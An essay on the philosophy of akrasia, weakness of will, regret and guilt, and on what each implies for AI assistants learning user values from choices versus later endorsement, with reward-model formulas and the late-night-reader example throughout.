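# Should AI learn what people value from their guilt, regret and weakness of will?

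## What akrasia, regret and guilt are, and why they could count as evidence

People often do one thing while thinking that another would be better, and feel bad about it afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato. It now also matters to people who build AI assistants, because assistants learn what people want partly from what they choose. Suppose someone reads on their phone past midnight, night after night, and regrets it every morning. An assistant on the phone has a record of the hours of reading and of the next day's messages about tiredness and wasted time. What should the assistant conclude about what this person values?

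The person's reading history is evidence that they value reading more than sleep, since they kept reading when they could have slept, but their complaints are evidence of the opposite. An assistant that relies on the history will have another article ready at half past twelve, while one that relies on the complaints might offer to lock the screen at eleven. The person may also value both, have struck a tolerable balance, and grumble because mornings are unpleasant. To choose between these interpretations, we need a clearer idea of what happened at midnight and what kind of feeling followed.

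### Acting against one's better judgement

What happened at midnight may have been akrasia, which means freely and intentionally acting against one's own better judgement. A person's better judgement is their overall view, at the time of acting, of which option is best, and it can be mistaken. Most recent discussion starts from a 1970 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) summarises his account, someone who does *b* acts akratically if they do *b* intentionally, believe that some alternative *a* is open to them, and judge that *a* would be better, all things considered.

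Many late nights fail this test. A person who falls asleep with the screen on has not stayed up intentionally, and a person in the grip of a compulsion may not believe they can stop. Someone who thinks at midnight that the novel is worth a bad morning is acting on their judgement, even if they think otherwise at seven. Tappolet, in an overview also titled *Weakness of Will*, stresses that the judgement and the action must occur at the same time, or else the person has only changed their mind. Knowing that reading is worse for one's health is also not enough, because people often reasonably do things that are worse in one respect.

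Akrasia so defined looks impossible, and Davidson explained why with two principles that most people would accept on first hearing.

- **P1.** A person who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks both are open, will do *a* if they intentionally do either.
- **P2.** A person who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Here *a* is sleeping and *b* is reading. If the person judges that sleeping would be better, then by P2 they want to sleep more than they want to read, and by P1 they will put the phone down if they intentionally do either. But they intentionally go on reading. It follows that they cannot have judged that sleeping would be better, so an akratic reader is impossible. The British philosopher R. M. Hare had accepted a similar conclusion. Davidson was certain that akratic actions happen, so he looked for the gap in the argument.

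He found it in the words "all things considered". A judgement that *a* is better in the light of some consideration only relates that consideration to the option, and leaves open whether *a* is better overall. This is so even when the judgement takes in everything the person thinks relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hercule Poirot thinking that the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard, without yet concluding that Mustard did it. In the same way, a person can think that everything they have considered favours sleep without concluding, flatly, that sleep is better. P2 applies only to the flat conclusion. On Davidson's account, the akratic person never draws that conclusion and instead concludes that reading is better. They are irrational, but they don't contradict themselves. Their irrationality lies in breaking what he called the principle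 of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on all the available relevant reasons. They have a reason to read, since reading is pleasant, but by their own standards they have no good reason to read instead of sleeping.

Most philosophers who have written on the matter since think that Davidson's account does not go far enough. The American philosopher Michael Bratman described a man called Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine on the night before an early start. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam has drawn the flat conclusion and acted against it, which is impossible if P1 and P2 are both true. Alfred Mele explains how Sam's case is possible by arguing that how strongly a person wants something can be out of line with how highly they rate it, especially when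 the reward is close at hand. This explanation has a problem too, because the further the desire departs from the judgement, the more the action resembles a compulsion.

If Davidson is right, the person who keeps reading has concluded, perhaps through bad reasoning, that reading is better, so each late night in the reading history records that judgment. But if someone like Sam is possible, a late night may show only which desire was stronger.

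### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton thinks that philosophers writing about weakness of will have been describing a different failure, akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he imagines a man who believes that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is akratic. He is also weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and each time given in to a rare steak. But if he cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop, Holton thinks we would find him odd, even culpable, but would not call him weak-willed.

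Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution in the face of the temptation it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed to hold firm against a temptation one expects to feel. He includes "unreasonably" because keeping a resolution can sometimes be mere stubbornness. He gives the example of a person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than expected.

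Akrasia and weakness of will usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. The unrepentant meat-eater is akratic but not weak-willed. Someone who swore at dinner to stop reading at eleven, but by midnight has decided that one more chapter is harmless, is weak-willed but not akratic, because at midnight their judgement and action agree. An assistant that asked for their view at midnight would find no conflict unless it also had their view from dinner. To count the broken resolution as a failure, it would also need a standard of reasonableness, which logs of behaviour don't contain. In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum gives the example of a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, reconsiders when one arrives, and decides that he should enjoy himself more. His mistake was making the resolution. Tenenbaum concludes that when breaking a resolution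 is irrational, the person has acted against their better judgement, so the traditional account was right.

Holton also claimed that his account matches what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Mele tested this by surveying students, and *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) reviews his results. When Mele asked students to define the phrase, about 15% mentioned doing something you believe you should not do, and only one mentioned doing something you had decided against. He then described Joe, a smoker who judges it best to quit but never decides to. About 80% agreed that Joe displays some weakness of will. But when Mele gave other students the statement that Joe does *not* display any, only 58% disagreed, a gap large enough to cast doubt on the method.

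May and Holton ran their own experiments, in which people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a character shows weakness of will. The first, with 97 participants, used four different stories, including one about a dieter who eats doughnuts and one about a Victorian wife who plans and begins an affair she thinks is wrong. The second, with 274 students, used four versions of one story about skydiving.

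| What the character goes against | Four stories | Skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both factors raised the ratings in both experiments, but neither alone was enough to make people clearly answer "yes". May and Holton infer that the ordinary idea of weakness of will is a cluster of features with no strict definition, so Mele's account and Holton's earlier one are both partly wrong. Moral disapproval seems to be one of the features. In a third experiment, people rated a student who abandons his reading to go out with friends as more weak-willed when the evening involved picking fights than when it involved pizza and a film, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. So a user who types "I was weak last night" may mean that they acted against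 their judgement, broke a resolution or both, and may mostly be expressing disapproval. Acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution are still worth distinguishing, and this report calls a single episode of either a "lapse".

### Regret, guilt and shame

Regret, in the sense relevant to lapses, is the painful thought that it would have been better to choose or act otherwise. Philosophers often use the word more widely. *An encompassing account of regret* (Richardson, 2025) describes it as the discomfort a person feels when, given something they value, things seem worse than they could have been. For the late-night reader, four hours' sleep seems worse than the seven they could have had, perhaps because they value a clear head at work.

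This structure is the best reason for treating regret as evidence. Nobody regrets short sleep unless something they care about suffers from it. Richardson adds that a person can value something without ever having judged it valuable, so regret sometimes surprises them by revealing a value they had not noticed. People would most like an assistant to learn a narrower class, their endorsed values, which are the things they stand by as worth pursuing when they reflect on them. Regret could be a way to find these, but it shows only that something matters, not whether it matters most. Richardson discusses the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who feels a sense of loss at not having become a doctor or a poet but does not believe that either life would have been better. Setiya hesitates to call the feeling regret. Richardson thinks it can be, and that people can likewise regret choosing the lesser of two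 evils while standing by the choice. The words "I regret" are weaker evidence than the feeling, since they often express a cool judgement or politeness.

Regret over a choice and regret over its outcome can be evidence of different things. Regret over a choice is about the decision, given what the person knew, and could be evidence of what they judged best at the time. Regret over an outcome can follow a sensible choice. For example, someone with a free morning ahead might reasonably stay up until two to finish a novel, then get an emergency call from work at six. They may bitterly regret the lost sleep, which is evidence that they value being rested, but not that they chose badly.

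Regretting a choice does not prove that it was a lapse. As Tenenbaum points out, the person might have changed their mind when they acted and changed it back afterwards. He answers this doubt with the case of a divorce lawyer who knows she must not gossip about a famous client and has resisted before. She tells a salacious story at a party and immediately thinks it was a stupid thing to do. To deny that this is akrasia, one has to suppose that she dropped a well-founded judgement for reasons she could see were bad, then returned to it minutes later, with no new information either time. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a more complicated explanation. The argument depends on the judgement being well grounded and stable both before and after the act. Regret on a single morning is therefore poor evidence of akrasia, but the evidence is much better if the person makes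 the same plan every evening and has the same regret every morning.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, distinguishes the driver's feeling from the regret any bystander can feel and from remorse, which belongs only to someone who takes themselves to be at fault. The driver knows he is not at fault but still feels he has to make amends in person, in a way that a payment from an insurance fund could not replace. His agent-regret is evidence of what he cares about and what he regards as his own doing, but not that he should have driven differently. A system that treated all distress after an action as a sign of a bad decision would wrongly conclude that he had made one. *Reasons for Regret* contains an argument that the thought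 behind agent-regret, "how much better if I had done otherwise", fits akratic actions as well as accidental ones.

Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong by a standard one feels bound by. The late-night reader might feel it after promising a partner to come to bed, or after snapping at the children over breakfast. Accounts differ on how to distinguish guilt from shame and remorse. Clark, in *Shame and Guilt*, quotes the psychologist Helen Block Lewis, for whom shame is about the self and guilt is about the thing done. Sussman, by contrast, ties guilt to the self, saying that it dwells on what one deserves for an act, while remorse dwells on the act itself. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* proposes that shame involves a sense of inadequacy compared with an ideal self, that guilt involves a sense of harmfulness and responsibility for a fault, and that one can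 turn into the other. If so, guilt could be evidence of a standard the person feels bound by, and shame could be evidence of the kind of person they want to be. They might not endorse that standard or ideal on reflection.

### Why the question arises for AI assistants

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then adjust it with human feedback. Paid raters or ordinary users see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or give a single answer a score. The developers use these ratings to fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number *r*. In the standard version, they tune it so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. They then train the assistant, by trial and error, to produce answers that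 score highly. This is only part of how companies train assistants, but it assumes that raters don't reliably pick what they themselves judge worse. The formula treats picking the less-liked answer as occasional noise. If a user gives a gripping article a thumbs-up at half past midnight and regrets it at seven, the thumbs-up counts as a sign of value, and the regret isn't counted unless somebody decides to collect it.

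There are four main positions on what to do about that. The first, common in economics, is to go by revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices suggest they prefer, and so to treat the late nights as what the person wanted. The second is to go by what the person endorses on reflection or regrets later, and to treat the late nights as mistakes. The third, defended by some philosophers, is that the lapse can be a better guide to what a person values than the judgement it goes against, because the judgement may be mistaken. The fourth comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. On this view, neither the reading nor the regret can show what a person values without a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as their real values that no observation of behaviour can supply.

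## The case for trusting what people choose

The oldest argument for going by people's choices is that people always choose what they judge best at the time. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody who knows, or even believes, that they could be doing something better will continue with what they are doing. If he is right, the late-night reader thinks at midnight that reading is better, whatever they think at seven, and an assistant can learn this from the reading history without asking. Economists give similar advice without having to deny that weakness of will exists.

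### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates, and based his argument on how people use words like "ought" and "good". Here is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of that argument, adapted to the example of the late-night reader.

1. People make judgements such as "I ought to go to sleep" in order to guide what they do. Descriptions, such as "this stone is rounder than that one", do not have this function.
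2. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description answers that question. A command addressed to oneself does: "Let me go to sleep."
4. So "I ought to go to sleep" entails "Let me go to sleep", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement must also accept the command.
5. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, provided that now is the time and one is physically and psychologically able.
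6. So a person who could go to sleep now, and doesn't, does not genuinely judge that they ought to.

This means that a choice proves what someone judged best, rather than just being good evidence of it. If someone kept reading when they could have slept, they must have thought reading was best.

Hare had two explanations for cases that look like akrasia. Sometimes the person is unable to do otherwise, like Medea, who he thought was helpless against her emotions. In other cases the person uses "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinions carry weight, would say they ought to. This second explanation is plausible for much everyday grumbling. Someone who says "I really should get more sleep" may only be reporting what doctors recommend, and an assistant that locked their screen in response would then be enforcing a standard they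 have never accepted.

Hare also challenged anyone who rejects his conclusion to explain why it is odder to think an action best and not do it than to think a stone the roundest in the vicinity and pick up a different one. If judging an action best had no special connection with doing it, the first should be no odder than the second. Michael Bratman, who does believe in akrasia, makes a related point. Without such a connection, working out what it would be best to do would matter to people only if they happened to care about it, as with working out what would be chic. So Hare's opponents need a connection between judgement and action that usually holds but can fail.

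The fifth step is the one to attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, everyone's first objection to his theory is that "I ought to" does not entail "I will". Hare eventually made a partial concession in a 1992 article. He accepted that different things go wrong in different cases of weakness of will, and that some may involve the kind of divided soul Plato described to allow for conscious self-contradiction.

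The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had already described a case that is awkward for Hare. A college serves an ice-cream bombe at High Table, cut into one segment for each person. Austin, who is very partial to ice cream, takes two, but he does not snatch them or wolf them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes. It is hard to believe that he was unable to stop at one. Someone defending Hare could insist that he was, but they would need evidence besides his taking the second segment, or the claim could never turn out false. If he would have put the second segment back on catching a colleague's eye, then he was able to stop at one.

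Austin's example is weaker evidence against the inverted-commas explanation, because he says only that the diner is conceivably going against his principles, and perhaps the diner thinks of one segment each as a rule for other people. Bratman's Sam, who drinks on the night before an early start, is a better case here because his reasons for abstaining are his own. Both of the things Hare describes surely happen, but they don't cover every case, so a choice is not an infallible sign of what the person judged best, though it could still be the best sign available.

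### The economists' case

The simplest argument for trusting the choice over the later complaint is that the choice involves a sacrifice. Someone who reads a novel until two gives up three hours of sleep, while complaining about it afterwards takes no sacrifice and may win sympathy from a tired colleague or show an irritated partner that the reader is at least sorry. The reader is also poorly placed to weigh the pleasure against the tiredness at seven, when the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left.

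In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the American economists Bernheim and Rangel defend trusting choices without relying on suspicion of what people say. Many economists assume that when a person picks *x* over *y*, the choice shows what they really want. Bernheim and Rangel drop this assumption. They suggest that choices are a proper guide to someone's welfare because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything else. Austin's diner therefore doesn't count against their view, since they make no claim about what he judged.

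Their difficulty is that people choose inconsistently. The same person may pick *x* on one occasion and *y* on another, depending on things like the time of the decision, the default or the way somebody presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel call these ancillary conditions. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* the ancillary condition, and write *C*(*X*, *d*) for the options the person is willing to choose in it. Then they define a relation *P\**:

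*x P\* y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any situation (*X*, *d*) in *G* where both *x* and *y* are available.

*G* is the set of situations from which the analyst has decided to take guidance. A person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*, written *x P\* y*, if they never choose *y* in a situation in *G* where they could have *x*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that *P\** never ranks options in a circle, however erratic the choices are. They also prove that if a person picks something in a situation in *G*, *P\** ranks no available alternative above it. Any other criterion with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options.

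Suppose the late-night reader, at nine one evening, sets the phone to lock at eleven. On another evening they forget to set the lock, and at midnight they choose to read. They have now chosen sleep over reading in advance and reading over sleep at the time, so *P\** ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel describe how some might trust the advance choice, because it was made at a distance from whatever causes lapses of self-control, while others might trust the midnight choice, because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. Choices alone cannot settle this disagreement. Asking the person which choice should stand would not settle it either, because they would have to answer before midnight, and that answer would be another choice made at a distance. We also cannot rely on what the person chooses on most nights. Bernheim and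 Rangel point out that there is no neutral way to count situations, and that a rare condition may be the one in which a person decides well.

They do let an analyst remove some choices from *G*. A situation is suspect if the person misperceived the options, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something or forecast the consequences badly. A choice in a suspect situation is a mistake if it contradicts the person's choices in other situations. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. Evidence of a mistake can come from brain research, a test of what the person knew, or the person saying that they neglected or misunderstood some information.

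Regret can therefore count, but only regret of a certain kind. Someone who says "I thought it was still eleven" gives a reason to disregard last night's reading, but someone who says "I knew exactly what time it was and read on anyway" does not, and theKnowing reader is the akratic one. Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that impairments which stop people from doing what they want may also be relevant, which could include compulsion but would not include Austin's diner. So the clearest cases of acting against one's better judgement do not count as mistakes on this account, and many people will think it misunderstands what "mistake" means.

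### Is there a "true" preference underneath?

Other economists have tried to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly, an approach known as preference purification. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. By that standard, the late-night reader "really" prefers sleep if they would go to bed with perfect self-control.

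Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist's job is then to work out what the inner agent wants. But nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent reasons, or shown that its preferences would be consistent. Infante and colleagues doubt that it could be System 2, the psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking. System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic system and seems to support it, so they see no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of preferences unaided.

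They give the example of Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. His imaginary counterpart, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a perfect memory. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there may be no formula for choosing between them based on these facts. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whatever is in front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of good reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

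The argument is strongest where there is no independent standard of error. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. They contrast this with an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. We can't tell from the difference which figure is wrong, even though it looks irrational. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails as having two conflicting systems. The late-night reader who makes a plan every evening and breaks it every night seems closer to this drug user than to Joe, who isn't failing to live up to any view of his own about cake.

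A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. This standard assumes less because it needs no inner agent, but it doesn't determine which of two conflicting attitudes should change. The statistician Leonard Savage found that two of his own choices between gambles broke axioms he accepted, and he reversed one of the choices. Infante and colleagues note that there is no reason to think his was the only correct way to remove the conflict.

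Their criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, whose method they call only "similar" to purification. Bernheim and Rangel discard some choices and rely on the rest where they are consistent, without claiming to have found an underlying preference. The criticism also weakens the idea that choices reveal stable preferences, because if the students had no fixed value for a mug, neither their selling prices nor their choices revealed one.

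### What a record of choices leaves out

On Mele's account of akrasia, a choice measures the strength of a desire, and factors unrelated to the object's value can change that strength. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch. Their hunger that day affected the choice, even though it had no bearing on how good a Mars bar would be the next week.

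Mele's point about rewards close at hand also weakens the argument from what people give up. The reader loses sleep by staying up with the novel, but doesn't feel the loss until seven in the morning. Choices are most trustworthy when their benefits and drawbacks are equally near.

Developers often use a formula to build trust in people's choices into AI systems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(*β*E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the choice's expected utility. *β* sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it approaches infinity, their chance of error approaches zero. With two options and *β* equal to one, this is the same formula that developers use to fit reward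 models. If someone reads instead of sleeping on nine nights out of ten, the formula gives reading a utility about 2.2 higher than sleep (the natural logarithm of nine) and treats the tenth night as noise. This is close to the majority rule that Bernheim and Rangel reject.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are often systematic, so a model that treats all errors as random noise will mistake some of them for preferences. They would rather model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation. A plan made on Sunday afternoon would then count for more than a tap on "next chapter". They also point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The late-night reader may be disposed to read on, and like doing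 so, without judging it better all things considered.

Their deeper complaint is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out. The reader may be up at midnight because they care about the novel, or because it is the only hour when nobody needs anything from them. The reading history would look the same, but in the second case a free hour at eight might suit them better than any book. An assistant with only the ranking could not predict this.

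The economists' best point still stands, and it concerns what people do about their regret. Suppose someone stays up late reading on their phone, has regretted it every morning for a year, and has never moved the charger out of the bedroom. Mele can explain why they read at midnight, but not why they leave the charger there at noon, when no novel is tempting them. They may not mean what they say, or may regret the tiredness but not the choice. They may believe each day that tonight will be different, which Bernheim and Rangel could treat as a forecasting mistake. Or they may need the phone nearby in case a parent falls ill. An assistant could begin to tell these explanations apart by offering, well before midnight, an easy way to limit the reading. Whether the person accepts would also be a choice, made when they aren't tempted to read.

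## The case for trusting what people endorse or later regret

An AI could learn what people value from what they think of their choices, rather than from the choices themselves. People may judge a choice one way while making it and another way the next day, and there are different reasons to trust each judgment. Someone who reads past midnight while thinking they should be asleep already has their own view of what matters more. By morning, they also know how good the novel was and how tired it has made them.

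### Wanting and valuing

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Both men have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates being addicted and tries everything he can think of to stop. The other may plan carefully how to get the drug, but never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Logs of what each man takes, and when, could be identical.

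Frankfurt explains the difference in terms of orders of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt focuses on second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Other second-order desires don't show which desire a person wants to act on. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By forming this volition he makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can intelligibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't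 care which of them moves him.

Unlike the addict, the late-night reader can put the phone down. But they too may have two conflicting desires and want the desire for sleep to win. On Frankfurt's account, this volition shows that the reader identifies with the desire for sleep, even if their reading history shows that the desire to keep reading was stronger.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. If a second-order volition is just another desire, it only adds one more competitor to the conflict, and a person could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had already argued that someone can commit to one desire so decisively that no further question arises, but Watson thinks this is an arbitrary place to stop. Frankfurt also admits in a footnote that people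 can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. For example, someone who has just read an interview with a chief executive who gets up at four may spend a week wishing they wanted to go to bed at nine, and an assistant would be unwise to reorganise their evenings around that wish.

Watson prefers to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good about doing so. More often, people see some value in what they want but want it more than that value warrants, as the late-night reader does. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values, combined with beliefs about the facts, produce judgements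 about what to do, all things considered. The person's motivational system moves them to act, and it overlaps with their values a great deal but not completely.

A lapse can therefore show something that an untroubled choice does not. If someone reads until two in the morning, we can tell from their reading history that they wanted to read. If we also know that they thought they should be asleep, we learn something the history doesn't show, which is that they rate something above reading, and highly enough for it to bother them in the middle of a good chapter.

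Watson doesn't think that saying you value something is enough to make it true. To value something is partly to want it, so if a person were never inclined to act on a value they claimed, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it. This concedes part of the economists' point. Someone who stays up late reading and claims to value sleep, but has never gone to bed early even with nothing to read, is probably wrong about what they value.

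He also points out that wanting something can be part of the reason for valuing it. Most people would be sorry to lose their appetite and live on tasteless capsules, however nourishing. Similarly, a keen reader might be sorry to become someone no novel could keep up late. An assistant that treated the desire to read as mere interference with that reader's values would misunderstand those values.

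A harder problem is where people's values come from. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson suggests that the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have exactly the desires they want to have, and he concedes that this is a problem for his own account as well as Frankfurt's. An assistant could create a mild version of the problem by spending six months recommending articles about the dangers of short sleep and then asking the person what they value. The answer might be calm and sincere, but it would partly reflect the assistant's recommendations.

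### Admitting a lapse and explaining it away

Watson describes how a desire can also temporarily "colour" what a person thinks worthwhile. While the desire lasts, its object seems worth pursuing, but in a calmer moment the person is likely to regret having been influenced by it. The weak-willed reader who decides at midnight that one more chapter is harmless may be in this state. If so, their judgement at midnight is poor evidence of their values, even though it is sincere and they act on it.

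The philosopher Alison McIntyre has argued that admitting a lapse is often better than rationalising it, which means finding a justification that makes the action seem best after all. Suppose two people read until two in the morning. Anna thinks, "I should be asleep, and I'm reading anyway." Ben tells himself that the novel will help him write better reports. Only Anna acts against her own judgement, so if rationality only required acting on one's judgement, Ben would be doing better. But Ben changed his judgement to suit his desire, and he can do the same tomorrow. Anna still knows what she was aiming for and can do something about her lapse.

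This doesn't make Anna's conduct rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McIntyre implicitly criticised her earlier writing in 2006 for neglecting the procedural side of rationality and for equating what is rational with what a person has most reason to do. Anna's procedure is faulty because she reaches a conclusion and then doesn't act on it. Ben's goes wrong earlier, where the fault is harder for anyone to notice, including Ben.

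Rationalising removes evidence that an assistant could use to learn what people value. Anna's lapse was informative because she acted against her own judgement, whereas Ben has changed his judgement to fit his action. His reading history looks like hers, but if the assistant asks him at midnight, he will sincerely say that reading is best. If he still believes his excuse in the morning, he will have nothing to regret.

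A badly designed assistant could encourage this. If it required a reason before unlocking the screen, people would give one, and some would probably come to believe it. A button marked "carry on anyway" would let Anna keep reading without having to pretend she approved.

### The authority of the later view

One advantage of looking back the next day is that the temptation is over. Michael Bratman gives this later view an important role in explaining how people stick to plans, and Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, sets out his argument using a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can detect intentions reliably and will pay in the morning whether or not you later drink it. You know that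 by noon you will either have the million or not, and that drinking will gain you nothing. So it seems you cannot form the intention.

Bratman's explanation is that you expect to regret drinking the toxin and not to regret leaving it undrunk. With ordinary temptation, you expect to regret abandoning the plan. If you plan at dinner to stop reading at eleven, you expect to be glad in the morning if you stop and to regret it if you don't. You can therefore reasonably stop at eleven, even if you would then rather keep reading. When your preferences at dinner and at eleven conflict, the view you expect to have in the morning decides between them.

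But why should the morning's view have this authority? One answer relies on a comparison with belief. If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, and that you will be no worse informed than you are today, it seems that you should believe it already. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, considers whether the same is true of preferences. She calls the principle Reflection for Desires:

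A person should prefer now that *p* be true if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in at least as good a position to know and evaluate the facts.

Harman argues that the principle is false, though it would explain some good everyday reasoning. She was once deciding whether to work on her paper or go to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. If the principle were true, an assistant that could predict people's settled later preferences could often infer what they should prefer now.

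### Being glad of the wrong choice

Her main example concerns parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear well enough to learn spoken language. They expect that without the implant he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, and that deafness will have helped shape his character, interests and friendships. They will love him as he is and won't wish he were someone completely different. They will therefore be glad they decided against the implant, so they conclude that they should decide against it.

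Harman accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. She thinks the parents' later gladness would be entirely reasonable, not a bias, even if they recognised that the implant would have been better for their son. Loving him includes valuing the person he has become. But when they make the decision, he is a baby, and they don't yet love the adult he might become. Their preference in twenty years will be reasonable because of that love, so expecting to have that preference gives them no reason to refuse the implant now.

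Harman believes that the parents should choose the implant, because she thinks being deaf closes off more than it offers. She acknowledges that this view is controversial, and many deaf people reject it. But her case against Reflection for Desires depends only on the weaker claim that the parents are not obliged to prefer refusing the implant. Someone who thinks either decision would be reasonable can accept that claim.

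She makes the same argument using the example of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and never wish him away, but she should still wait. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. So the girl could use "I'll be glad I did it" to justify either choice.

The choice that would make someone *more* glad can still be the worse one. Harman gives the case of Mary, who has four children, a career and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had him, she would love him intensely and find the thought of being without him unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. Training assistants on hindsight ratings, which people give to advice once they know its consequences, could therefore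 reward bad advice, since Mary might give her highest rating to an assistant that had advised her to have the child.

Expected gladness is still a sign that a choice is good, though it isn't what makes the choice good. In Harman's example of working on a paper, working was the better option, which is both why she should have worked and why she would be glad she did. Harman thinks this is the usual situation. The sign becomes unreliable when the gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, or when it would come from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

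The philosopher R. Jay Wallace draws a more extreme conclusion from similar cases. According to Jones in *Regret and Affirmation*, he thinks that being unconditionally glad that someone exists commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for their existence. Jones notes that this would require her to affirm the Great Irish Famine, one of the events that made the lives of people she loves possible. She replies that love gives her a reason to be glad they exist, but no reason to affirm all the history behind them. People can also regret something in one respect and not in another, without reaching an overall verdict. A woman who had a son at fourteen can be glad that he exists and still think that she ought to have waited. If an assistant asked only whether she regretted her decision, she might truthfully say no, and the assistant would miss her belief that she ought to have waited, which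 could help another fourteen-year-old.

### Could regret mislead in the same way?

The reverse of Harman's argument would be a case in which someone reasonably regrets a choice that was right. They would reasonably wish they had chosen otherwise, even though things had gone better in every way they should care about. Harman says this would require a reasonable aversion, in place of the attachment that explains the parents' gladness.

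Harman considers torture, which is so horrible that it might seem reasonable to regret any choice that led to it. But it is hard to think of a case in which being tortured would be best for someone. Perhaps it would be if it were the only way to save their child, but then it seems they could not reasonably regret it. She leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist.

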